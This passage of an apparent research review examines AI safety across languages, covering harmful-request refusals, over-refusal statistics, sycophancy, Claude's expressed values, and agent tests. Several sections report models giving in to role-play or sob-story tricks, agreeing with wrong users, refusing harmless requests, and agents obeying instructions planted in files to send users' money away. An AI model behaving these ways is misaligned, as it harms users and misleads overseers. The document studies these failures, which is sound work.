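The score distinguished harmful from harmless requests well even in languages that were not used to build it. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 percent of the time. This was often true even where the model rarely refused. But in the low-resource languages, harmful requests scored lower overall, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, the models refused many of the harmful requests they had previously failed to refuse, which is evidence that the weak signal was part of the cause.

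They then built a correction that adjusts the score at which a request counts as harmful, using only 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. Before the correction, the models refused harmful requests in the low-resource languages about 34 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Afterwards, the difference was 54.5 points. That is a big improvement for so little data, but the models still failed to refuse many harmful requests. The three models also differed in how much of the problem came from a weak signal and how much from a failure to act on it. All three date from 2024, so frontier models may not fail in the same way.

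The result helps explain how large models could become safe in Bengali without much safety training in that language. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely takes place outside English and a few other high-resource languages. If that is true of OpenAI and Anthropic, the near-zero gaps of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably due to cross-lingual transfer. A model that represents harm in much the same way in every language can apply in Bengali what it learned from English examples.

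Filters may also explain part of the difference between commercial and open-weight models. Many commercial products run separate classifiers that block harmful requests or answers, while someone who downloads an open-weight model gets no such filter unless they add one. The Frontier Model Forum says it's unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, the filters or both.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that a gap persists. They blame uneven pretraining data, a shortage of human feedback in these languages, and safety training that transfers poorly. Much of their evidence on refusals comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including the 2023 results from MultiJail, so the review doesn't contradict the small gaps in newer frontier models. Some of the evidence is more recent, such as a 2025 study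 in which the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people.

The review also describes a risk of adapting an open-weight model to a new language. In one experiment, further training on a new language weakened a model's safety behaviour even though the training data was harmless. A university that improves a model's Yoruba could therefore accidentally make it less safe, and would need to test its refusals again before release.

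## Do other safety-relevant behaviours carry over between languages?

Refusing dangerous requests is only part of safe behaviour. A model that refuses every request for a weapon in Hindi may also refuse harmless questions, or agree with a user who is wrong about a medicine. Researchers have measured these behaviours much less often than refusals of dangerous requests, and the results are mixed. The leading closed models are somewhat more cautious in Korean than in English. Small open-weight models agree with users more readily in some languages with little text. Claude's manner also varies between languages in ways that Anthropic didn't choose.

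### Less harmful answers in Korean

The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* compares English with Korean. The data company Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute assembled 1,235 requests about weapons, political violence, crime and military secrets. Most disguise the harmful aim with a trick, such as a role-play or a sad story. The 670 requests that depend on a particular place or institution have four versions, which combine English or Korean with an American or a Korean setting. The other 565 have only an English and a Korean version.

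Each request comes with up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful details that an answer might contain. Each question has a weight *w* between 1 and 3, depending on how dangerous the detail would be, and *y* is 1 if the answer contains it and 0 if not. The risk score of an answer is

risk = 100 × Σ(w × y) / Σw,

and a safe refusal scores zero. If the details have weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that contains only the first scores 50. Three grading models vote on each question.

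Across 14 models, risk scores were about 10 points lower in Korean than in English. Moving the request from an American to a Korean setting lowered them by about 4 more. The drop was largest for Mistral Large 3, at 28 points, while Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3 had no significant drop. Scores varied more by model than by language, with model averages ranging from 6 to 51.

Part of the drop probably occurs because designers refined the tricks on American models, and a trick that depends on wording or pacing can work less well in translation. To test this, the researchers cut every request down to one or two plain sentences. Models then complied, on average, only 0.9 points less often in Korean.

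That average combines two opposite results. The five closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, still complied 4.5 points less often in Korean. Five open-weight models from outside Korea complied 6.0 points more often in Korean, although most of them had looked safer in Korean when the requests contained tricks. Their lower risk scores in the main experiment are therefore a poor guide to how they treat a Korean speaker who asks directly for something dangerous.

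### Caution or less help?

Each harmful request in the test has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic, such as asking whether to clean a toilet with ammonia, bleach or both. Refusing a harmless request is over-refusal. The table gives the percentage of requests that models refused. The last two rows cover only the 670 requests with a specific setting, so the cleanest comparison is between the first two rows.

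| Version | Closed models, harmful | Closed models, harmless | Open models, harmful | Open models, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2 | 7.0 | 23.2 | 4.6 |
| Korean | 65.9 | 11.3 | 26.5 | 5.9 |
| English, Korean setting | 63.7 | 10.9 | 25.4 | 6.7 |
| Korean, Korean setting | 68.2 | 14.7 | 29.2 | 7.9 |

The closed models refused more requests in Korean than in English, but they were slightly worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Their refusal rate was 4.7 percentage points higher for harmful requests and 4.3 points higher for harmless ones. In English, the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for a harmful request as for a harmless one, compared with 15 times as high in Korean. The models were 1.6 times as likely to refuse a harmless question on a sensitive topic in Korean as in English.

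Refusals explain only part of the drop in risk. When the researchers excluded refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful answers in Korean. Claude Opus 4.5's remaining answers scored 8.3 points lower and GPT-5.2's 4.3 points lower. The models may have withheld dangerous details, or their Korean answers may have been less informative on every subject. The experiment can't separate these explanations because, for harmless requests, it recorded only whether a model refused, not how useful its answer was.

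The length of the answers isn't good evidence of lost content in Korean either. Korean answers had less than half as many characters as English ones (about 1,650 against 3,570), but Korean script writes a whole syllable as one character. The Korean answers were longer when measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

The models' written reasoning provides some evidence of real caution. The model recognised the trick in its reasoning but not in its answer in 37 percent of the cases where Korean made it safer, compared with 21 percent of the cases where Korean made it less safe. This suggests that in Korean, models more often acted on a suspicion that they had ignored in English. However, another model classified the cases, and the pattern doesn't establish a cause.

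Korean also has far more digital text than Bengali or Swahili, so the same models could behave differently in those languages.

Developers' own figures cover more languages but often combine them. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 pools its results for all tested languages in its single-question tests on child safety and mental health. A pooled rate still limits how high the failure rate in any one language can be. For example, if a test had ten languages with equally many requests and every failure were in the same language, that language's failure rate would be ten times the pooled one. The first two columns of numbers give Opus 5's pooled rates without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), and the last two give this worst case, all in percent.

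| Topic | Unsafe answers | Over-refusals | Unsafe answers, worst case | Over-refusals, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.72 | 0.09 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Eating disorders | 3.11 | 0.01 | 31.1 | 0.1 |

If about ten languages were tested, over-refusal on these topics must therefore be rare in each of them. The pooled rate of unsafe answers on eating disorders is much less informative, because it is consistent with a large gap between languages. A gap that large is unlikely, though, since it would require perfect results in nine languages.

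OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra gives fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless requests. These overall improvements don't establish that Telugu speakers benefited equally.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong or propose something dangerous. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 38 languages with 4,950 prompts per language, on topics from entertainment to illegal activities. The study tested six open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, none of them a frontier model.

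The models didn't write anything. For each prompt, the researchers supplied one answer that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated how likely the model was to produce each. For an answer made of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the score is the average log-probability of a token, given the prompt and the tokens before it:

S = (1/n) × Σ log P(tᵢ | prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

If the agreeing answer scores higher, the prompt counts as a case of sycophancy. This method keeps a model's clumsy writing from affecting the result.

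All six models were more sycophantic in five languages that are nearly absent from instruction training, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao, than in 19 high-resource languages. The gap ranged from 11.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 points for Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages. The gap was no smaller on dangerous topics. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 19.8 points on topics such as drug use and 18.2 points on neutral ones.

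The results for a middle group of 14 languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, are more relevant to mid-resource languages. Two models showed almost no gap in sycophancy between this group and the high-resource languages. Gemma 3 12B was 0.8 points more sycophantic in the middle group, and Sarvam-M was 1.0 points less sycophantic. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training aimed at these languages, which is plausible given how badly Sarvam-M did outside them.

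The larger gaps may partly reflect poor comprehension. A model that understands no Khmer might choose between the two answers almost at random, and would then look sycophantic about half the time. Some models preferred the agreeing answer more than 70 percent of the time on dangerous topics, which is too often to be explained by random choice. Poor comprehension could still explain this if agreeing answers repeat more of the user's words, because a weak model might prefer repeated text that is easy to predict.

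Shah and colleagues also found that models were more sycophantic in languages where the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, produces more tokens per word. They call this a driver of the problem, but the evidence is weak. Languages with inefficient tokenization also tend to have little training data, which could cause both the inefficiency and the sycophancy. They also count words by the spaces between them, and Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't normally put a space after every word. This inflates the number of tokens per word for these three languages, where sycophancy was highest.

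### The values Claude expresses

The closest evidence about frontier models comes from Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, such as commenting on a plan. There were about 5,000 for each pairing of a model (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7) with one of 20 languages.

A Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, Claude expressed in each conversation. Anthropic then summarised the values that tend to occur together as four scales. It adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users themselves expressed, so the results shouldn't simply reflect that Hindi speakers ask about different things.

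| Scale | Languages nearest the first end | Languages nearest the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or polished execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

The difference overlaps with sycophancy, because rigour here includes challenging a user's assumptions and asking for evidence, while warmth includes praising the user's ideas. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. If the plan is bad, the Hindi speaker may be worse off.

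But warmth isn't a fault in itself, and some of the difference may be ordinary politeness, since Hindi marks respect in its grammar. Anthropic says it doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable or what causes it, though uneven training data is one possibility. Parity is easy to define for refusals, because a request for a bomb recipe is equally dangerous in every language, but equal scores might be the wrong target for warmth. A more useful test would check whether Claude points out the same serious flaws in the plan in both languages, however politely it does so.

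The four scales capture only 15 percent of the variation in the values Claude expressed. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned the labels, and that Anthropic's checks couldn't fully rule out bias by language in the labels. If Sonnet more readily labels a Hindi sentence as warm, part of the measured difference between languages comes from the labelling.

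### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

The government bodies that ran the joint chat test on Gemma and Mistral later tested agents in nine languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two unnamed models on 156 tasks per language. In some tasks, the user asked for help with fraud. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file or website contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it behaved safely, and refusing a harmless task counted as a failure.

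The larger, closed model passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open-weight model passed between 14 and 35 percent. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only because of the larger model, and there was no consistent pattern across languages. With 156 tasks, the margin of error on a pass rate of 46 percent is about 8 percentage points either way, so many of the differences could be noise.

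The pass rates also depend on both how safe and how capable the agents are. Agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks even in English, and translation errors sometimes broke the software in other languages. One of the models replied in Telugu to only about half of the Telugu tasks. A more capable agent would complete more of the harmless tasks but might also complete more of the fraudulent ones, so these results do little to predict how safe newer agents will be.

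### How far to trust the graders

Most of these studies rely on one model to judge another. In the joint chat test, Vij and colleagues found that the model grader and human experts disagreed on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages. They disagreed most often in Japanese and Telugu, followed by Mandarin at 10.6 percent. Japanese and Mandarin have plenty of text, so a shortage of training data can't be the only reason for the disagreement.

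Agents were even harder to grade. Seah and colleagues used two graders. The better one disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Both graders were usually more lenient than the reviewers, but in Mandarin they were stricter.

A grader that is more lenient in one language than another can completely hide a gap in safety between them. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 percent of requests in English and 15 percent in Telugu, and the grader misses 10 percent of the unsafe answers in English and 40 percent in Telugu. The measured rate of unsafe answers is then 9 percent in both languages.

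The same problem could exaggerate the fall in risk that *ROK-FORTRESS* found in Korean. The paper measured how well grading models agreed with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.5's kappa was 0.80 on the original English requests and 0.65 on the translated Korean ones, and almost every other grading model also agreed less with people in Korean. When people graded a sample of 97 tasks, they still found the Korean answers less harmful for all five models checked, though the difference was significant for only two. Risk probably does fall in Korean, but the size of the fall is less certain.

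The form of refusals varies by language. According to Vij and colleagues, models tended to avoid a blunt no in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi. In Cantonese, they sometimes steered the user towards something legal without declining the request. A grader that counts only explicit refusals could mark such an answer as compliance. In every language, the models usually explained their refusals or offered alternatives, but reviewers found this supporting information worse in Farsi than in English.

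### Which languages the tests cover

The table shows which of five safety tests include each of ten large languages: Hindi, Bengali, Urdu, Vietnamese, Telugu, Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Javanese and Yoruba. AILuminate, a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of harm.

| Test | Languages in total | Included from the ten |
|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 10 | Bengali, Javanese, Swahili, Thai, Vietnamese |
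| Joint chat test | 10 | Swahili, Telugu |
| Joint agent test | 9 | Hindi, Swahili, Telugu |
| AILuminate | 3 | none (Hindi and Tamil planned) |
| *ROK-FORTRESS* | 2 | none |

Swahili is in three of the five tests, but Urdu, which has more than twice as many speakers, is in none. Yoruba is also missing from all five. Smaller studies fill some of the gaps. For example, Aziz and colleagues tested three small models in Yoruba.

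The Frontier Model Forum says that tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or with advanced cyberattacks, are especially concentrated in English. *ROK-FORTRESS* is a partial exception, with 389 requests about such weapons and explosives. But it scores the content of answers, whereas the Forum wants tests to measure uplift, or how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

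Measuring uplift in Swahili would require people who know both the language and a field such as virology, and an estimate of what a Swahili speaker could find without the model. The same answer might give more uplift in Swahili than in English because there is less on the web in Swahili, although a determined attacker could also search in English. Translators are harder to hire because the test questions are sensitive and export-control laws can restrict who may read them. The Forum also warns that English-only tests may underestimate a model that draws on technical knowledge available mainly in other languages.

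### What has a record over time

A forecast needs comparable measurements from at least two dates. Of the behaviours below, only the refusal of plain harmful requests has them.

| Behaviour | Measurements across languages |
|---|---|
| Refusing plain harmful requests | two, with MultiJail in 2023 and 2026 |
| Resisting tricks | single measurements with different tests (*ROK-FORTRESS* and the joint chat test) |
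| Avoiding over-refusal | single measurements with different tests (*ROK-FORTRESS* and the study by Aziz and colleagues) |
| Avoiding sycophancy | one, in small open-weight models |
| Expressing similar values | one, in Claude conversations from May 2026 |
| Acting safely as an agent | one, in nine languages |

Even results from two dates can't show when the gap closed between them, or whether it closed steadily. The two joint tests don't form a series because they used different tasks and models, and either change could explain a lower pass rate in the second. Combining scores from successive system cards is also risky. Anthropic notes that its older models' scores vary from card to card because it updates its tests.

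Sycophancy would be one of the easier behaviours to track, since Shah and colleagues have released their prompts and code. Anyone could repeat the test on newer open-weight models. Closed models are harder to test because the method needs the probability of every token in a fixed answer, which commercial services often don't provide.

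## Does a shortage of text in a language delay parity?

The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) gives a reason to expect lasting gaps. Models learn from the web, where English accounts for nearly half of all addresses, while many languages of poorer countries are scarce even if hundreds of millions of people speak them. With less text, a model will be less accurate and less useful in those languages. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, part of the World Bank's online development atlas, adds that English supplies a disproportionate share of high-quality training text.

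The argument that a shortage of text delays parity already looks wrong for exam questions. Claude closed almost all of its gap in Yoruba within 14 months, and the amount of Yoruba on the web can't have grown nearly enough to explain that. But exams are an easy case, and the argument could still hold for other abilities.

### How much text there is

Many languages have very little text on the web. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* (2026) lists 122 languages that each have less than 0.1 percent of the pages in a recent Common Crawl archive. The title's figure of 1.7 billion speakers is rough, because Keenable found speaker numbers for only seven of the 122.

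Shares of websites are a poor guide to training data because developers discard much of the text they collect. Two research teams have published counts of the tokens left after filtering. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (He, Benhaim and colleagues, 2024) used Common Crawl text for every language except English, for which it used a private collection. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) used MADLAD-400, a public collection also built from Common Crawl. The table gives both counts in billions of tokens, with a dash for each missing figure.

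| Language | 2024 count | 2025 count |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,390.5 | 2,800 |
| French | 46.0 | 363 |
| Hindi | 12.8 | 7.9 |
| Bengali | 9.5 | – |
| Tamil | 5.6 | – |
| Telugu | 2.8 | – |
| Swahili | – | 0.77 |

In the 2025 collection, English has about 350 times as much text as Hindi and 3,600 times as much as Swahili. These ratios are reliable only to an order of magnitude, because the two counts of French text differ by a factor of eight.

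### What ten times less text costs

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will do from its size and the amount of text it trains on. It predicts the loss, which measures how badly the model guesses the next piece of text in documents it hasn't seen. The usual form is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text, because language is not perfectly predictable. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate by training many models.

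For models trained only on Hindi, Longpre and colleagues estimated

L = 0.52 + e^6.03 / N^0.39 + e^8.03 / D^0.39

Cutting the text to a tenth multiplies the last term by 10^0.39, or about 2.5. The table applies the formula to a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Hindi text, in tokens | Loss due to limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 billion | 1.04 | 1.62 |
| 7.9 billion (the actual amount) | 0.42 | 1.00 |
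| 79 billion | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 2.8 trillion (as much as English) | 0.04 | 0.62 |

Ten times more text would lower the loss by 0.25. A model a hundred times larger, trained on the same text, would lower it by only 0.05, because the model's limited size adds only 0.06 to the loss. So if the formula is right, developers can't make up for missing Hindi text by building bigger models. If the amount of Hindi text doubled every three years, a tenfold increase would take ten years.

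He and colleagues reached a similar result by a different route. They trained more than 100 models, with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on mixtures of 23 languages in five groups. Their formula adds the share *p* of the training text that comes from a language's group:

L = (E + A / N^α + B / D^β) × p^−γ

The exponent γ was 0.131 for Indian languages and 0.068 for the Germanic group, which includes English. Cutting a group's share of the text to a tenth therefore raises its loss by 35 percent for Indian languages and 17 percent for Germanic ones. In one mixture, Indian languages made up 7.9 percent of the text, and the loss on them was 41 percent higher than for a model trained only on Indian languages. The percentage was the same at 85 million parameters and at 1.2 billion.

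This argument is serious, but it has two weak points. First, the formulas are unreliable far outside the range of the experiments. The estimate of *E* for Swahili is zero, which would mean a model with enough text could predict every word of Swahili perfectly. That is impossible, so the prediction for Hindi with as much text as English is also somewhat doubtful.

The more important weakness is that loss averages over everything in a text, including spelling, names, idioms, news and arithmetic, so the formula predicts a higher loss in Hindi but not which abilities will suffer. A model can be bad at guessing which idiom a Hindi journalist will use next and still answer a Hindi question about photosynthesis correctly.

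### How much English text helps in Hindi

The formula for Hindi assumes that the model reads nothing but Hindi. Real models read many languages, and Longpre and colleagues built a formula that takes this into account. They trained 774 models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters and tested them in 48 languages. Their formula replaces *D* with an effective amount of text:

D_eff = S(D_target) + Σ τᵢ S(Dᵢ) + τ_other S(D_other)

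The first term is text in the language itself. The second is text in up to three other languages, each with its own weight τ, and the third is everything else. The function *S* reduces the value of text that is repeated in training.

The weights matter because there is so much English. If a token of English were worth only a hundredth of a token of Hindi (an invented value), 2.8 trillion English tokens would be worth 28 billion Hindi ones, more than three times the Hindi text in the collection. In the example above, the loss would fall from 1.00 to 0.81, most of the way to the loss with ten times more Hindi.

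Text in other languages also seems to affect a model's loss in a given language. The formula explained 70 percent of the variation in loss among multilingual models when it counted only text in the language itself, and 98 percent when it also counted text in other languages.

A direct test of transfer gave less encouraging results. The researchers compared a model trained on 42 billion tokens of one language with a model that divided its training equally between that language and a second one. If the second language made no difference, the bilingual model would need 84 billion tokens in total to reach the same loss, 42 billion in each language. They defined a transfer score as

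score = (2d − d_bi) / d

where *d* is 42 billion and *d_bi* is the total that the bilingual model needed. A positive score means that the second language helped.

The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Taken at face value, −0.39 means that the bilingual model needed about 100 billion tokens in total. About 50 billion of those were in the language being tested, 20 percent more than the single-language model needed, so on average the second language hindered learning. Urdu scored poorly with every partner language.

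These results come from models with 2 billion parameters, and most of the scores are estimates based on other training runs. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. Interference was weaker in larger models, so it is probably much weaker in a frontier model, though nobody has published this test at that scale.

He and colleagues found almost no transfer between language groups. They held the share of Romance languages constant, varied the shares of Germanic and Slavic ones, and saw no noticeable change in the Romance loss. When they split the Indian languages into two groups, more text in one group did lower the loss in the other. But their Indian group is based on geography rather than family, since it contains both Hindi and Bengali, which belong to the same family as English, and Tamil and Telugu, which don't. *ShapleyLaw* (2026)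 disputes that transfer stays within families. In its example, Japanese text helps with Chinese much more than Spanish text does, although Japanese and Chinese belong to different families. The two languages do share many written words.

These experiments mostly show transfer of vocabulary and spelling, as one would expect from small models judged by their loss. They provide little evidence about whether a large model that learns to prove a theorem in English can also prove it in Tamil.

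Facts can cross between languages more easily, though not perfectly. In Yao and colleagues' contamination experiments, a small model could use exam answers learned in Spanish, and to a lesser extent in Korean, when it took the exam in English. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translated 12 English tests into 61 languages and checked how often a model gave the same answer, right or wrong, in two of them. Agreement was highest between related languages, but English agreed fairly well with most language families. The models seem to share some knowledge across languages, so a fact learned in English has a good chance of being available in Bengali.

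### Adding languages to a model

Developers once worried about what researchers call the curse of multilinguality, in which each added language takes up room in a model and makes it worse at the others. Longpre and colleagues measured it by training models on 4 to 50 languages in equal shares. They fitted

L = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

where *K* is the number of languages and *D* is the text per language. The positive exponent 0.11 is the cost in capacity. The negative exponent −0.04 is a small benefit, because each language needs slightly less text of its own when there are others.

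To go from 10 languages to 40 without losing quality, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which means about 32 percent less text for each language. The computing required would rise nearly fourfold, almost in proportion to the number of languages.

If the model stays the same size, the capacity term grows by 16 percent and the text term shrinks by 5 percent. For a language short of text, this can still lower the overall loss. In the Hindi example, limited capacity accounts for 0.06 of the loss and limited text for 0.42, so the change would add about 0.01 and subtract about 0.02. Combining the two formulas is rough, but it suggests that crowding is a minor problem for Hindi in a large model. Crowding matters more for small models, which is consistent with Claude Haiku's persistent weakness in Yoruba.

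Building on a multilingual model also gives a language a head start. Longpre and colleagues compared training a new model on a single language with continuing to train one that had already been trained on a trillion tokens in 420 languages. The new model caught up only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. For Hindi, even the lower figure would take 18 passes through the entire Hindi collection. Some of the head start comes from Hindi text in the multilingual model's earlier training, so not all of it is transfer from other languages. Still, a developer with a few billion tokens of Hindi has little reason to train a new model from scratch.

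### Reading the same text again

If there isn't enough Swahili, a model can read the same Swahili several times. Longpre and colleagues describe the value of repetition with the function *S*. For a collection of *U* unique tokens and a total of *D* tokens read, where *D* is larger than *U*,

S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

The constant λ determines how quickly repeated text loses value. With an invented value of 0.1, training on the same text four times is worth 3.6 times as much as training on it once, and training on it ten times is worth 6.9 times as much. More repetition can never raise this above 11 times.

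On that assumption, repeating the text could lower the loss nearly as much as adding ten times more text. Their multilingual model was already trained on the Swahili collection about nine times. But in their experiments, the gains for Hindi and Swahili flattened after many repetitions. Repetition also can't teach a model a fact or an expression that the collection doesn't contain.

### Translated and synthetic text

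Developers can also produce more text by translating English or having a model write it. Translation quality is no longer the main obstacle for large languages. Han and colleagues had people rate GPT-4o's translations of test questions on a five-point scale. On a matched sample, the translations scored 4.71 for preserving meaning, compared with 4.74 for OpenAI's professional translations of the same exam. In larger samples, GPT-4o scored 4.87 in Thai and 4.84 in Vietnamese. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and newer models are better.

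In principle, a developer could use translation to produce far more Telugu text than the web contains. There is also some evidence that small amounts of synthetic text can change a model's behaviour. Deng and colleagues, for example, made ChatGPT much safer outside English by training it on examples it had written itself.

But a translated token is probably worth less than an original one. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier work on translation models in which synthetic text followed a different scaling exponent from natural text, so adding the two together in the formula would be a mistake. Translation also carries over the subjects of the original. A Telugu version of an American encyclopedia would teach a model the Telugu words for American institutions, but nothing new about village councils in Telangana. Translations can also be stiffly phrased, and a model trained on them may learn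 to write that way.

### Tokenizers and the choice of text

Some of the disadvantage comes from decisions developers can change. Many tokenizers give most of their vocabulary to English, so a common English word is a single token, while a Hindi word becomes several.

The results of He and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the difference. With a tokenizer published by OpenAI, their models had a loss of 2.83 per token in Germanic languages and 0.64 in Indian ones. The loss was lower in Indian languages because the tokenizer splits their words into fragments, which are easier to guess than whole words, and not because the models were better at Hindi than at English. If a Hindi sentence carries about as much information as its English translation, these figures suggest that it needs about four and a half times as many tokens.

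That also changes the estimate of how much text there is. The 12.8 billion Hindi tokens in the 2024 count are 0.9 percent of the English total, but dividing by four and a half reduces that share to 0.2 percent, close to the 0.28 percent in the 2025 count. Token counts made with an English-centred tokenizer can make a language seem to have several times more text than it does.

Longer token sequences cost users more and leave less room for long documents, but their effect on quality seems modest. Longpre and colleagues trained single-language models using either a vocabulary built for that language or one shared by hundreds of languages. They estimate that for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on all the text in the collection, the shared vocabulary raises loss by about 2 percent in Hindi and 9 percent in Swahili. English also did worse with the shared vocabulary, so better tokenizers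 would narrow the gap only slightly.

The mixture of training text matters more, and a language's share of it can differ from its share of the web. In Longpre and colleagues' multilingual model, English made up only 5 percent of the training text. Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Thai and Vietnamese each made up 1.42 percent, the same as French. Bengali had 1.34 percent, Urdu 0.82, Swahili 0.72, Javanese 0.11 and Yoruba 0.06.

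The way developers add up losses across languages can also put a language at a disadvantage. He and colleagues calculated which training mixture would give the lowest total loss across five language groups. When they added the groups' losses directly, the best share for Indian languages was 12 percent. When they first divided each loss by what the group could achieve on its own, it was 30 percent. Indian languages had looked as if they needed little help because their loss per token was low.

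*MuBench* provides a good natural experiment by comparing Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with two models built from it, Babel-9B, which targets the 25 most widely spoken languages, and Sailor2-8B, which targets Southeast Asian languages. The table shows their average percentage scores across all tests, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B for comparison. The weakest models in the study score about 30% in most languages, which is close to guessing.

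| Model | English | Bengali | Javanese | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 | 42 | 38 | 33 | 32 |
| Babel-9B | 57 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 32 |
| Sailor2-8B | 54 | 35 | 48 | 32 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62 | 54 | 47 | 42 | 45 |

Babel's additional training raised its Swahili score by 12 points without lowering its English score, and it now beats a model eight times its size in Swahili. Sailor2's training raised its Javanese score by 10 points but lowered its English and Bengali scores. Enough Swahili and Javanese text already existed for a large improvement, but the original model had made poor use of it. When a language has enough text that models have used poorly, parity can come as soon as a developer decides to work on that language.

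### Reasoning in English

A model can read a question in Bengali, work out the answer in English, and translate only the result into Bengali. It then needs enough Bengali to understand the question and write the answer, but not to reason well in it.

In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) tested this with six open-weight reasoning models, including QwQ-32B. They started the models' reasoning with a short phrase, such as "let me think step by step", in either English or the language of the question. The models answered the school maths problems of MGSM and 198 expert science questions from GPQA Diamond, which the researchers had translated into Danish and five Indian languages. Each model answered every question four times.

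The models usually answered more questions correctly when they reasoned in English. The advantage was larger in languages with less text, and much larger for science questions than for school maths. Reasoning in English made less difference in Danish. The models' science scores also varied much less across languages when they reasoned in English.

This agrees with QwQ-32B's results on Swahili exam questions, which were far better when the model's reasoning began in English. The model had most of the knowledge and reasoning ability it needed but couldn't use them in Swahili.

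When a model reasons in English about a question in another language, translation is the weakest step. In one Hindi problem, a man has three pen friends who each send him two letters a week, and he writes the same number back. Each letter has five pages, and a page takes him six minutes, so he spends 3 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 180 minutes, or three hours, writing each week. QwQ-32B answered correctly when it reasoned in Hindi, but when it reasoned in English, it read the sentence as two letters in total and answered two hours.

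Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to identify which wrong answers were caused by translation. In school maths, translation caused 77 percent of the errors in low-resource languages, which they say include Thai and Bengali, and 30 percent in high-resource ones. In the science test, the figures ranged from 33 to 44 percent. The low-resource maths figure is probably too high, because GPT-4o mini agreed with human reviewers only 77 percent of the time, and Peter and colleagues found that many of the original MGSM questions were themselves badly translated.

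These are also shares of the wrong answers, so if a model gets 90 percent of the problems right, mistakes in translation cause it to miss fewer than 8 in 100 problems. These mistakes should become rarer as models understand the language better, and GPT-5's corrected scores in Telugu suggest that frontier models now make very few on simple problems. Working in English may remain a disadvantage for longer on questions that depend on a legal term or a proverb.

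### Do larger models close the gap?

Han and colleagues conclude that the gap between English and other languages doesn't consistently narrow as models grow, and begins to close only when English scores approach the maximum. They tested GPT-4o and open-weight models with 0.5 to 83 billion parameters. The open-weight models had only been pretrained and couldn't reason before answering.

Their figures favour larger models more than this conclusion suggests. The table shows the Qwen2.5 models' scores on StoryCloze, in which a model picks the more sensible of two endings to a story. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so the last column compares only the part of each score above 50.

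| Parameters | English | Average over languages | Gap in points | Above-chance score relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 71.4 | 54.3 | 17.1 | 20% |
| 1.5 billion | 80.8 | 56.2 | 24.6 | 20% |
| 7 billion | 83.9 | 61.9 | 22.0 | 35% |
| 14 billion | 85.8 | 66.5 | 19.3 | 46% |
| 32 billion | 86.8 | 68.2 | 18.6 | 49% |
| 72 billion | 87.3 | 71.9 | 15.4 | 59% |

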